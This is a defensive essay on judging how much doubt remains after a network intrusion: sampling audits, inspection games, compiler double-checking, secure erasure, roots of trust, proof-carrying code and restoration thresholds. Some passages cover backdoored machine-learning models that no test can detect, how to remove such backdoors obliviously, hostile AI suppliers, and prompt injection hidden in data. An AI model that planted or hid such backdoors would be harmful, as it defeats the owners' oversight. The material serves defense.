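An intruder will alter as few machines as the purpose requires. Rivest assumes this too, and accepts that auditors who want to detect any fraud at all must in the worst case test everything. In a message titled *Re: Tamperproof devices and backdoors*, sent to a cryptography mailing list, Ian Farquhar (2001) considers designers who take apart a random sample of their own security chips to check that the factory followed their design. If altering one chip in 1,000 yields enough valuable data to be worth the trouble, taking apart one chip has a 0.1 percent chance of finding an altered one. In a company network, altering one machine may be enough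 if it distributes software updates to all the others. Owners should inspect every machine of that kind and sample the rest.

Rivest also assumes that the test is always right. If the test finds only 90 percent of implants, even inspecting all 1,000 machines gives a 90 percent chance of catching a single altered one. For ten altered machines, the required sample rises from about 260 to about 290 if the test's misses are independent. But an intruder will often put the same implant on all ten. If the test can't detect that implant, the auditors will miss all ten copies however many machines they inspect.

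### Why the choice must be random and secret

The sampling figures hold only if the intruder can't predict which machines the auditors will inspect. If auditors always start with the servers in head office, an intruder who knows this will put the implant on a machine in a branch office.

A small game shows what the owners should do instead. They have time to inspect one of two machines, a server or a laptop, and the intruder has put an implant on one of them. An undetected implant costs the owners 3 units on the server and 1 on the laptop. An inspection always finds the implant if it is there. The owners' losses are:

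| | Implant on the server | Implant on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Owners inspect the server | 0 | 1 |
| Owners inspect the laptop | 3 | 0 |

If the owners always inspect the server because it matters more, the intruder uses the laptop and the owners lose 1. If they always inspect the laptop, the intruder uses the server and they lose 3. But if they inspect the server with probability 3/4 and the laptop with probability 1/4, they lose 0.75 on average wherever the implant is. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the intruder, so the owners can publish them as long as they keep secret which machine they have picked this time.

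Mathematicians have studied such inspection games since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on verifying treaties. Rudolf Avenhaus applies one to ticket checks on public transport in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004). No fixed choice is stable, because passengers stop paying if nobody checks, and checks waste money if everybody pays. The best rate of checking makes the expected fine equal to the fare, which is one passenger in 20 for a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60.

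The frequency of checks in Munich was about right by this formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone. An intruder who can read the auditors' calendar has the same advantage. Owners should therefore make the random choice outside the suspect network, with dice if necessary, and keep it off that network until the inspection starts.

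*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and an opponent who may break the rules more than once. The inspector detects a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens. The inspector's best plan depends only on the size of the penalty and on how many periods and inspections are left, not on how many violations have already succeeded. This is convenient for owners after an intrusion, because they don't know what they have already missed. With two periods, one inspection and a penalty as large as the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3.

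Von Stengel also shows that an inspector who commits to the random plan in advance can deter violations as long as any inspections remain. But deterrence does not help against implants already in place, and it works only on an intruder who has something to lose from discovery.

### Estimating what testers have not found

The simplest statistical method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened is the rule of three, which uses the same 3 as Rivest's formula. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. After 300 operations without the complication, a surgeon can take 1 percent as the maximum risk.

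The rule works for surgeons because their future patients will resemble their past ones. If a tester sends a login program three million random inputs and none opens a backdoor, the rule shows that at most about one in a million random inputs would open one. This limit doesn't apply to an intruder's input, because the intruder won't choose it at random.

Testing gives limited assurance even against accidental faults. Littlewood and Strigini assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. If the program has run for a time t without failing, there is then an even chance that it will run for at least another t. Regulators ask for roughly a billion hours of failure-free running from critical aircraft systems. To have an even chance of that under these assumptions, a tester would first have to observe a billion hours without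 failure, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one set of test data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

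*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about other things, such as whether the equipment that runs the tests and judges the results is completely trustworthy. After an intrusion this doubt is serious, because the intruder may have altered that equipment.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brings a more refined method from ecology to fuzzing. It compares a fuzzer to a biologist catching insects in a rain forest. Each new program behavior is a species, and the number of species seen only once or twice indicates how many are still unseen. If most of the catch is species seen only once, there are probably many more to find.

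*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug when none has yet. This can't be higher than the probability that the next input reaches new code, which testers can estimate. The older estimate of that second probability divides the number of pieces of code reached exactly once by the number of inputs tried. It can be badly wrong because one unusual input may reach hundreds of new pieces at once. In an invented example, 100 inputs have reached 1,021 pieces of code exactly once, which gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which in this example is three out of 100, or 3 percent. On real programs, the median error of their estimate was a fifth of the older one's.

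These estimates assume that inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers break this assumption because they use earlier results to choose new inputs, so the chance of finding a given error rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) corrects for this.

No such correction works against an intruder who holds the trigger. For a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, which needed a valid digital signature, the estimated residual risk can fall close to zero. The estimate is correct, because the next random input will almost certainly not open the backdoor, but the intruder can open it on the first attempt. Böhme limits his claim to what lies within the fuzzer's search space. Auditors can still use the estimates to decide when to stop one kind of search and try another.

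### What months of quiet operation are worth

Owners often take comfort when a restored system runs for months without trouble. Bayes' rule applies to this evidence too, using the chance that an implant would have become noticeable by now instead of the detection rate.

Suppose one clean audit leaves a 9.1 percent chance that an implant remains, and that any remaining implant has a 2 percent chance each day of doing something the owners would notice. The chance that such an implant would go unnoticed for 90 days is 0.98^90, or about 16 percent. If the owners notice nothing for 90 days, the chance that an implant remains falls to 1.6 percent.

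If half of the remaining implants wait for a signal or a date more than 90 days away, 90 days of quiet operation lower the chance that an implant remains only to 5.5 percent. A longer quiet period can't lower it below 4.8 percent unless the waiting implants become active. Waiting implants limit the value of quiet operation just as a blind spot limits the value of audits. If all the remaining implants wait, the 90 days don't lower the chance at all.

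The last case is the most realistic for a capable intruder. Littlewood and Strigini's estimate of an even chance of another failure-free period assumes a constant failure rate, which is reasonable for accidental faults. An implant that waits has a failure rate of zero until a time its maker chooses, which may well be after the owners have relaxed. The clean audit makes matters worse, because an intruder who can get an implant past the auditors is probably careful enough to make it wait.

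A period without suspicious activity is stronger evidence against implants that have to act to be useful than against ones that can stay dormant. A program that steals new documents has to send them somewhere, and the longer it waits, the less it steals. But seeing no such traffic is evidence only if the owners would have noticed it.

### False alarms and confirmed finds

False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring. If the auditors in the first example also raise a false alarm in 20 percent of clean networks, only 400 of the 500 clean networks pass, along with the 50 whose implants the auditors missed. The chance that a network that passes still has an implant rises from 9.1 to 11.1 percent. In the formula, 1 − p becomes (1 − p)(1 − a), where a is the false alarm rate.

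The effect on alarms is much larger when implants are rare. In the example, 450 of the auditors' 550 alarms are real, so an alarm has an 82 percent chance of being real. If the same auditors check each of 10,000 programs, and ten contain implants, they raise nine real alarms and 1,998 false ones, so an alarm has less than a 0.5 percent chance of being real.

Even after analysts have confirmed an implant and removed it, the system is usually less safe than its owners had thought before the discovery, because the implant shows what kind of intruder they are dealing with.

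Suppose half of all intruders leave no implants. The other half use each of ten hiding places with a probability of 30 percent, independently of the others. Before any search, the chance that at least one of nine given places contains an implant is 48 percent. If the auditors confirm an implant in the tenth place, the owners know that this intruder leaves implants, and the chance for the other nine rises to 96 percent.

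An implant that auditors find and remove is still evidence that another may remain. In this example, if auditors with a 90 percent detection rate search all ten places and find nothing, the chance that an implant remains is 1.4 percent. If they find and remove one implant and the other nine places look clean, the chance is about 31 percent, more than 20 times as high.

These figures assume that one implant doesn't make another less likely. If the owners knew that the intruder had left exactly one implant, finding it would show that no others remained. But an intruder who wants to keep access has good reason to leave a spare, so owners should not assume there is only one without specific evidence.

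### The objection that the prior is invented

All of these calculations start from a prior, which is a guess because nobody has measured how often intruders of a given kind leave implants. A critic can fairly ask why the owners should trust the result. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as infeasible and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion".

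Using a supposedly neutral prior still requires a guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different neutral priors can give conflicting advice when an event has never occurred. After 100 trials without the event, for example, one common neutral prior gives an expected probability of about 1 percent and another gives about half that. The paper recommends being "candid" instead, by putting all available information into the prior and stating it openly.

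Past recoveries provide less information than owners might hope. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the owners began with no opinion about its reliability, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92 percent. The calculation also assumes that someone knows the ten systems were clean, but often people know only that nothing has happened since.

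A better reply to the critic is to repeat the calculation for a range of priors. The table assumes a 90 percent detection rate outside any blind spot.

| Prior | One clean audit, no blind spot | Two clean audits, no blind spot | One clean audit, 20% blind spot | Any number of clean audits, 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% | at least 2.2% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 21.9% | at least 16.7% |
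| 90% | 47.4% | 8.3% | 71.6% | at least 64.3% |

The guess matters, since the doubt after one audit without a blind spot ranges from about 1 percent to almost 50 percent. But in every row, two independent audits are much better than one, and a 20 percent blind spot removes most of the benefit of the second audit.

The owners can also work backwards from their restoration threshold, the highest remaining doubt at which they expect restoring the service to do more good than harm. Suppose it is 5 percent. With no blind spot, one clean audit brings the doubt below the threshold if the prior was below about 34 percent, and two clean audits do so if it was below 84 percent. The owners then only have to judge whether their prior is above or below the break-even value, and people who disagree about the exact number may still agree about that.

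The same method shows that, with a prior of 50 percent, clean audits, however many, can bring the chance of a remaining implant down to 5 percent only if the blind spot holds less than about 5.3 percent of the implants such an intruder would leave. Owners can sometimes defend that figure for an ordinary criminal group whose methods investigators have seen many times. They have no data to support it for an intruder who is better at hiding implants than their auditors are at finding them.

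## What a weaker defender can establish without finding the implant

Owners who can't estimate how much their searches miss can instead use methods that don't require recognizing an implant. Some show that a machine has no room for one, and others remove any implant without detecting it. These methods work even against an intruder much cleverer than the owners, as long as certain assumptions about the equipment hold.

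### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Thompson's compiler put a backdoor into every new copy of itself although its source code was clean. Henry Spencer suggested a test for such compilers in a short internet posting in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, named the test, proved that it works and tried it out. Suppose the owners have the source code of a compiler, A, and a suspect executable (the form that the machine runs) that A supposedly produced by compiling its own source. They also have an unrelated compiler, T. They proceed as follows:

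1. Compile A's source with T, which gives an executable X.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with X, which gives an executable Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

X and the suspect executable contain different bits, because different compilers produced them, but both should behave as A's source specifies. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers will translate it into different instructions, but both versions print 4. Similarly, X and a clean copy of A should give identical results when they compile the same source. If that source is A's own, X produces Y and the clean copy reproduces itself, so Y matches the clean copy. A copy with Thompson's backdoor contains extra instructions that T and X would not add, so it does not match Y.

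A match shows that the executable does what its source code specifies. Wheeler proved this formally with an automated theorem prover and tested the method on four compilers. One was GCC, a large, widely used C compiler. Another was a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor. It translated an ordinary program correctly but altered a tiny login program, and the test exposed the backdoor. Such attacks also occur outside the laboratory. In 2009 a virus called Win32.Induc infected compilers for the Delphi language, which then put the virus in every program they compiled.

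The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and a complete record of how the original was built. Wheeler recommends first repeating the original build with A itself. He found that this often fails for innocent reasons, because many organizations don't record everything needed to reproduce a build.

Bruce Schneier explains in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a 2006 blog post, that the test can work even if T has a backdoor, because it misses a backdoor only if both compilers have the same one. The owners therefore need one clean compiler but don't need to know which one it is. They can also choose T after the attack and keep their choice secret. T can be slow, run on an obsolete computer, or be a simple compiler that they write themselves. An intruder who controlled the network for months may have altered every compiler on it, so T should come from somewhere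 the intruder never reached.

A related objection is that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Wheeler replies that two teams may well make the same mistake, but they won't both accidentally write a backdoor that recognizes and copies itself. He concedes that two compilers could mistranslate A's source in the same way, and the test would then miss the error.

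After a successful test, an implant could still be in the source code, so somebody has to read the code, and the reader may miss a planted bug that looks like an accident. A match also doesn't show that the compiler behaves as its users expect. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. The owners should also use another computer to read the suspect executable from the disk, in case the intruder has altered the operating system too.

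### Leaving no room for malware

Malicious software has to be stored somewhere. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed filling a device's memory so completely that nothing else fits. They had in mind cheap devices with little memory, such as sensors. In its simplest form the method has four steps:

1. Cut the device off from everything except a trusted computer, the verifier.
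2. Send the device enough random bits to fill all its writable memory.
3. Have the device send the bits back.
4. If every bit is correct, install the software the owners want.

Suppose the memory holds n bits and malware occupies k of them. The other n − k bits can be in at most 2^(n−k) states. The device's answer depends only on what it has stored, so it can give at most 2^(n−k) different answers. But the verifier chose one of 2^n equally likely strings, and each answer is correct for only one of them. The chance that the device answers correctly is therefore at most 2^(n−k) / 2^n, which is 2^−k.

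Malware that keeps 10 bits has at most one chance in 1,024 of passing. A 100-byte (800-bit) program has about one chance in 10^241. Cleverer malware does no better, because the calculation covers every possible way of compressing the random data.

Perito and Tsudik acknowledge that the method uses a lot of resources, but consider it practical just before a software update. Karame and Li (2015), in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, also report that it takes considerable time and energy on older sensors. The device can save traffic by returning a short checksum instead of the whole string, but the guarantee then also depends on the checksum being hard to forge. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) points out that erasure is also useful when a device changes owners, because it protects the previous owner's data and gives the new owner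 proof that no malicious software is present.

The proof holds only if the owners know how much memory the device has. Malware could stay in a memory chip they don't know about and still return every bit correctly. The device must also get no help from other computers. If it can reach one by radio, it can store the random data there, keep the malware, and fetch the data when the verifier requests it. Owners can shield the device, or time its replies, since fetching data from a distant computer would take too long. Finally, the program that carries out the erasure is usually in a small read-only part of the memory. That part can't be overwritten, so the owners have to trust whoever made it.

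### Starting a whole computer from a known state

An ordinary computer is harder to clear than a sensor because it contains many small processors, each with its own memory. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) lists malware found in network cards, disk controllers, USB controllers, routers and firewalls. Such malware can survive repeated restarts.

Their aim is to establish a root of trust, which means showing that the computer contains all the content the owners chose and nothing else, and that it starts running their program from that state. Clearing the processors one at a time wouldn't achieve this. A malicious controller that is still waiting for its test can rewrite one that has already passed, then delete the instruction that did it. A fast controller can also do part of a slower one's work, which leaves the slower one room for malware. The verifier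 therefore has to test all of them together:

1. Tell every processor to fill its memory and registers (the small stores it calculates with) with content the owners have chosen.
2. Send each processor fresh random numbers.
3. Have each one compute a value from the random numbers and its entire contents.
4. Check that each value is correct and that it arrives exactly on time.

The computation in step 3 is a polynomial. Let the contents be the words v_0 to v_d, where a word is the unit of memory the processor handles at once. The random numbers supply a value x and determine a second list of words, s_0 to s_d. The processor computes

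H = (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d + ... + (v_1 ⊕ s_1)x + (v_0 ⊕ s_0), modulo p

where ⊕ combines two words bit by bit and p is a large prime number. If a single word of the contents is wrong, the result is almost certainly wrong too.

The timing catches malware that has a copy of the right contents but takes up extra space or does extra work. Gligor and Woo prove that, in a detailed model of a real processor, no program can compute H with less memory or in less time than the standard method. If 64 random numbers determine the list s, the standard method needs 86 words of working space and about 2,280 steps for each word of memory it covers. An adversary that substitutes another computation to save space or time has at most a 3/p chance of getting the right answer, which is about one in 700 million on a machine with 32-bit words.

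This result matters for a weaker defender because it holds however much computing power the adversary has. The adversary might break every code in use, but it still can't predict truly random numbers. The owners need a source of such numbers, a trusted verifier connected directly to the machine, and a correct specification of every chip in it. They must also check, as Gligor and Woo's protocol does, that malware hasn't scheduled an interruption for just after the test, when it could take control again.

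The specification is the weakest of these requirements. Manufacturers rarely publish complete ones, and a processor with an undocumented memory, or with a malicious circuit like A2, can pass the test. The test also doesn't cover the contents of the disks, which the owners have to check afterwards, starting from the clean state. Gligor and Woo describe their performance measurements as preliminary, and researchers are still developing the approach. For example, *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) aims at the same kind of guarantee for embedded devices, such as medical instruments and industrial controllers.

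### Checking a proof instead of a program

It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. But if somebody proposes 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, without having to trust the person who proposed them. Likewise, finding a formal proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check it line by line.

The computer scientist George Necula used this in proof-carrying code, which he introduced in the 1990s. It lets a computer safely run a program from a supplier it doesn't trust:

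1. The owner publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may read and write only its own part of memory.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The owner's computer works out, from the program itself, the exact statement that has to be true if the program obeys the rule.
4. A small checker confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof ends in that statement.

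If somebody alters the program before it arrives, either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects it, or the altered program still satisfies the rule. This holds even if the supplier is a hostile AI system more capable than anyone on the owner's staff. A second account that vouches for the code, like the one in AISI's July 2026 test, might persuade a human reviewer but doesn't affect a proof checker's result.

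The guarantee covers only the rule that was proved. A login program that accepts a second, secret password can still stay within its own memory, so proving that it does would not exclude the backdoor. To exclude it, the owners need a correct rule about who may log in. A hostile supplier who can choose which rule to prove, or help write it, may be able to leave a gap that the owners don't notice.

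In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, an operating-system kernel, follow a formal specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for every line of code. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and several hundred lines of lower-level code were correct. Later work checked the machine code itself, which removed the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still depended on the hardware being correct. A computer with a malicious circuit in its processor is therefore compromised even though the theorem about seL4 is true.

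### Removing a backdoor from a model without detecting it

The undetectability theorems show that no feasible test can find certain backdoors in neural networks, but owners may still be able to remove them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method develops an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To get 37 + 45 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 68, and asks for 37 + 68, which is 5, and 45 − 68, which wraps around to 77. The user then asks for 5 + 77, which is 82, the right answer. All three replies will be correct more than half the time, so the user can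 repeat this with fresh random numbers and take the most common result, which is almost always right, without finding out which inputs the program gets wrong.

A backdoored model is similar, since it is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker has chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to get a safe prediction from such a model if the quantity it predicts is close to a linear function of the inputs:

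1. Pick two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, in such a way that each of the two, taken alone, is an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its predictions on those two inputs only.
3. Extend the line through the two predictions to the input of interest.
4. Repeat with new random inputs and take the median of the results.

The attacker may have chosen the input of interest, but the owner never submits it to the model. The attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers on many ordinary inputs, or the model would fail a simple accuracy test. Randomized smoothing, a common defense, takes a vote among inputs close to the one of interest. It doesn't offer this protection, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all of those nearby inputs.

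Extending a line magnifies errors. For a model with 100 inputs, the suspect model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs for the final answer to be accurate to within 1 unit. The attacker can still bias the answer by choosing where it falls within that margin. An improved version of the method removes this systematic bias if the noise in the real data is harmless.

Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method that produces a complete clean model for functions such as shallow decision trees. The method uses the suspect model only to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from trustworthy data.

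Success here means the cleaned model behaves almost exactly like one the owners could have obtained without the suspect model. The only security assumption concerns the world the model describes, for example that the true relationship is nearly linear, not the attacker's skill. But the relationships that language models learn are far more complex, and nobody has a comparable proof for them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. The owners must also run the procedure on a clean computer, since an implant there could change the answers afterwards.

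### Rebuilding and physical destruction

Rebuilding is the most familiar way to avoid a search. The owners set up new machines, install software from copies they believe to be good, and move only the data they need. If they shred the old machines, they destroy every implant in them, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Unlike a root-of-trust test, this doesn't require a specification of the old hardware.

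Wiping the old disks and reinstalling the software achieves less, because an implant in the firmware can survive it. If the owners can't afford to replace everything, they should at least replace the parts whose firmware they can neither read nor overwrite. They may want to keep some old equipment for better AI auditors to examine later, which is safe only if nobody ever reconnects it.

Destroying the old machine doesn't remove an implant from anything the owners carry over to the new one. They can trust a copy of the software from before the intrusion only if they know when the intruder arrived, and the earliest trace in the logs may be later than the actual entry. A copy straight from the vendor avoids that uncertainty, but the owners then have to trust the vendor. New hardware may come from a supplier the intruder has compromised. Buying it from an ordinary shop chosen at random makes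 it harder for an intruder to tamper with that machine, but doesn't help if the factory altered the whole production run.

The owners usually need to keep their data. Converting documents and databases to a very simple format, such as plain text, removes hidden programs but not false data, such as altered bank details for a supplier or an entry that gives the intruder an administrator account. Plain text can also carry a prompt injection for an AI system that reads it later. Somebody therefore has to check accounts, permissions and payment details against a source outside the old system, such as paper contracts or the people concerned.

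Rebuilding works best combined with the other methods. The owners can test the new hardware for unexpected content before using it, start it with a kernel like seL4, and compile the rest of their software with a compiler that has passed Wheeler's test. For example, the proof about the kernel assumes a clean start, which a root of trust provides.

### The objection that the doubt only moves

All these methods rely on something the owners haven't proved clean, such as a second compiler, a verifier, a proof checker or a chip factory. A skeptic can say that they only replace one unproven thing with a smaller one. Virgil Gligor, who helped devise the root-of-trust method, makes a strong case of this kind against "zero trust", an approach to network security in which no user or device gets access merely because it is inside the company's network. According to SoS-VO's *Zero Trust in Zero Trust*,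 a summary on a security research site, a presidential order of May 2021 required US agencies to adopt zero trust by 2024.

*Zero Trust in Zero Trust?* (Gligor, 2022) defines trust as belief in a security property without evidence. Zero trust would then mean having full evidence for every such belief, which Gligor considers too expensive in practice and, for some devices, impossible. Suppose the owners can't open a device and can only send it challenges. If malware has a 1/p chance of answering one challenge correctly, its chance of answering i independent challenges correctly is 1/p^i. That is never zero, so correct answers can't prove the device clean. Monitoring the device can't prove it either, because malware can communicate rarely or hide its messages in ordinary traffic.

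Gligor also argues that dividing a network into smaller zones doesn't by itself reduce the trust required, because the zones depend on each other. For example, two programs may run in separate compartments but control devices on the same internal connection, and a malicious driver in one compartment may be able to make its device write directly to the other compartment's device. The number of possible attacks between zones can grow with the square of the number of zones. Ten zones form 45 pairs, and 100 zones form 4,950.

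His first argument is correct but matters little in practice. With p at about two billion, malware has less than one chance in 10^18 of passing two challenges. The assumptions are a much bigger source of doubt. If there is a 1 percent chance that the intruder has used a memory chip missing from the specification, which the challenges can't detect, the doubt stays at about 1 percent or more no matter how many challenges the device passes.

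The usual reply to the skeptic is that a smaller base is easier to check. Auditors who are 99.99 percent sure of each component can be 99.9 percent sure of ten together, but far less sure of 10,000. They also have time to examine ten components much more closely. In Research Features, a science magazine, Gligor argues that a simple external verifier is enough to establish a root of trust, and that people can prove the verifier trustworthy without relying on other unverified components.

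The trusted base has to be out of the intruder's reach as well as small, since a single implant in it defeats everything that relies on it, and a capable intruder will aim for it. A proof checker of a few hundred lines meets both conditions if it runs on a computer bought after the intrusion and never connected to the old network, but not if it runs on one of the old servers. Owners can also avoid depending on a single base, for example by repeating Wheeler's test with several unrelated compilers, so that an intruder has to corrupt all of them in the same way.

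The owners still have to trust something, but they have some choice in what. They can rely on a few things that the intruder probably never touched instead of a large network that the intruder controlled. They can't avoid trusting the hardware's design and manufacture, so these methods offer the least protection against an adversary that can influence chip production.

### What the owners can truthfully claim

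The first statements in this table hold however clever the intruder is, provided the equipment is what the owners believe it to be. Later statements depend increasingly on what the intruder chose to do.

| Statement | Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "At the time of the test, this memory held only these bits." | Secure erasure or a root-of-trust test | The device has no unknown memory and no outside helper; the verifier is clean; the random numbers are unpredictable |
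| "This program obeys this written rule." | Machine-checked proof | The checker and the hardware work correctly, and the rule covers what matters |
| "This compiler does what its source code specifies." | Diverse double-compiling | The second compiler and the comparing machine don't have a matching backdoor |
| "This model's answers are within this margin of a clean model's." | Removal without detection | The true relationship is as simple as the method requires; the computer running the method is clean |
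| "None of the old hardware is in the new system." | Replacement and destruction | The inventory is complete; the statement doesn't cover the new hardware, the software or the data |
| "This file is identical to our stored copy." | Bit-by-bit comparison | The copy predates the intrusion or was out of the intruder's reach; the comparing machine is clean |
| "An audit that finds 90 percent of our test implants found none here." | Audit with a measured detection rate | The intruder's implants are no harder to find than the test implants |
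| "We found nothing." | Any audit | Somebody looked and reported the result honestly |

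## When the remaining doubt is low enough to restore service

Audits and rebuilding, even together, cannot bring the remaining doubt to zero, so the owners have to decide whether it is low enough to restore service. How much doubt is acceptable depends on what the service does. A level that is tolerable for a hospital's appointment system may be far too high for the controls of a power grid.

### The threshold formula

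Let q be the remaining doubt and a the probability that the intruder uses an implant if one remains. L is the loss if that happens, and B is the benefit of running the service instead of leaving it shut. B and L have to be in the same unit and cover the same period. Restoring brings the benefit B, and with probability q × a it also brings the loss L. On average, restoring is therefore worth it if

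B > q × a × L, or equivalently q < B / (aL)

The quantity B / (aL) is the restoration threshold.

The networks in the earlier example have a prior of 50 percent, a blind spot that holds 20 percent of implants, and audits that find 90 percent of the rest. We assume that the intruder would use half of any remaining implants, so a is 0.5. Restoring a hospital's scheduling system would gain it 10 units and an attack would lose it 100 units, so the threshold is 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 20 percent. After one clean audit, the doubt is 21.9 percent and the expected loss is 10.9 units, so the hospital should keep using paper. After a second clean audit, the doubt is 17.2 percent and the expected loss is 8.6 units, so the hospital should restore the system.

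A grid operator wants to restore its control system. Restoring it would bring a benefit of 50 units, but an attack would cause a loss of 10,000, so the threshold for doubt is 1 percent. If the operator treats its two clean audits as independent and ignores the blind spot, it calculates a doubt of 0.99 percent and restores the system. With the blind spot included, the doubt stays at or above 16.7 percent no matter how many audits come back clean. Restoring the system at 16.7 percent would bring a benefit of 50 units and an expected loss of 833.

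| Evidence | Remaining doubt | Hospital scheduling (threshold 20%) | Grid control (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean audit, no blind spot | 9.1% | Restore | Stay shut |
| Two independent clean audits, no blind spot | 0.99% | Restore | Restore |
| One clean audit, 20% blind spot | 21.9% | Stay shut | Stay shut |
| Two clean audits, 20% blind spot | 17.2% | Restore | Stay shut |
| Any number of clean audits, 20% blind spot | At least 16.7% | Restore after the second | Stay shut |

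The grid operator could reduce the remaining doubt to 1 percent by auditing alone only if the blind spot held no more than about 1 percent of the implants this intruder would leave. No audit can show that, so the owners of some services will never reach the threshold by searching.

All of these inputs are estimates, and a is usually the least certain. After two audits, the hospital should restore service only if a is below about 58 percent. If it assumes that the intruder would certainly use a remaining implant, its threshold for remaining doubt falls to 10 percent, and audits can't reduce the doubt that far either. An intruder who hid an implant well probably meant to use it, so owners with no evidence about a should set it close to 1.

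### Lowering the stakes instead of the doubt

If auditing can't bring q below the threshold, the owners can lower q by rebuilding the system or raise the threshold by lowering a and L.

Mine clearance is a useful comparison because people have long had to live beside ground that nobody can prove safe. Robert Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, points out in a 2026 article in *Counter-IED Report* that the risk from mines depends on both the hazard and what people do near it. A minefield that nobody enters harms nobody, so removing 80 percent of the mines and then letting people in increases the risk. Similarly, a half-cleaned control system is more dangerous connected than switched off. People can also limit their use of dangerous ground. *Quality Standards for Demining* (Trevelyan, 2000) describes Cambodian families who use mined land in the dry season, when the ground is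 hard, and keep their children and animals off it in the wet season, when mines go off more easily.

The grid operator can do something similar. Suppose it cuts the control system off from every outside network, which lowers a from 0.5 to 0.1, and stations crews who can take over by hand at the main substations, which lowers L from 10,000 to 2,000. The restricted system is less useful, so B falls from 50 to 40. The threshold is now 40 / (0.1 × 2,000), or 20 percent, so two clean audits are enough.

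The estimate of a is the doubtful step in this calculation, because isolation works against an implant that needs an outside command or has to send data out, but not against one that waits for a date and then opens the circuit breakers by itself. If the operator fears sabotage more than spying, it should leave a at 0.5, which makes the threshold 4 percent. The operator then has to rebuild the system or restrict it further, for example by letting it display readings but not operate switches.

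### When another audit or a rebuild is worth its cost

Another audit is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the owners do. The grid operator in the first example will stay shut whatever the auditors report, so a further audit of the same kind would not help it decide when to restore service. It might still help the operator choose which machines to replace first.

Suppose the hospital's benefit of 10 units comes from ten weeks of service, so it loses 1 unit for each week it stays closed. After one clean audit it would stay shut. A second audit has a 94 percent chance of coming back clean, and restoring service would then be worth 1.4 units on average. The second audit is therefore worth about 1.3 units, and the hospital should pay for it if the fee and the loss from the delay add up to less than that. Even a free audit would be worthwhile only if it took no more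 than about nine days.

A third audit of the same kind has a 0.6 percent chance of finding an implant. Finding one would save 40 units (an expected loss of 50, less the benefit of 10), so the audit is worth about 0.24 units, or less than two days of closure. A new method that covers half of the blind spot has a 7.5 percent chance of finding an implant, so it is worth about 3 units, more than twelve times as much.

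The same comparison works for a rebuild. A rebuild that leaves a doubt of 2 percent would raise the average value of the hospital's service from 1.4 units to 9, so it is worth doing if its price and delay total less than 7.6 units. For the grid operator, a rebuild that leaves a doubt of 0.5 percent makes full service worth 25 units, while one that leaves 1 percent gains nothing. If the rebuilt system reuses old data or hardware that the intruder could have altered, the operator may not be able to get the doubt down to 0.5 percent, and in that case will have to isolate the new system as well.

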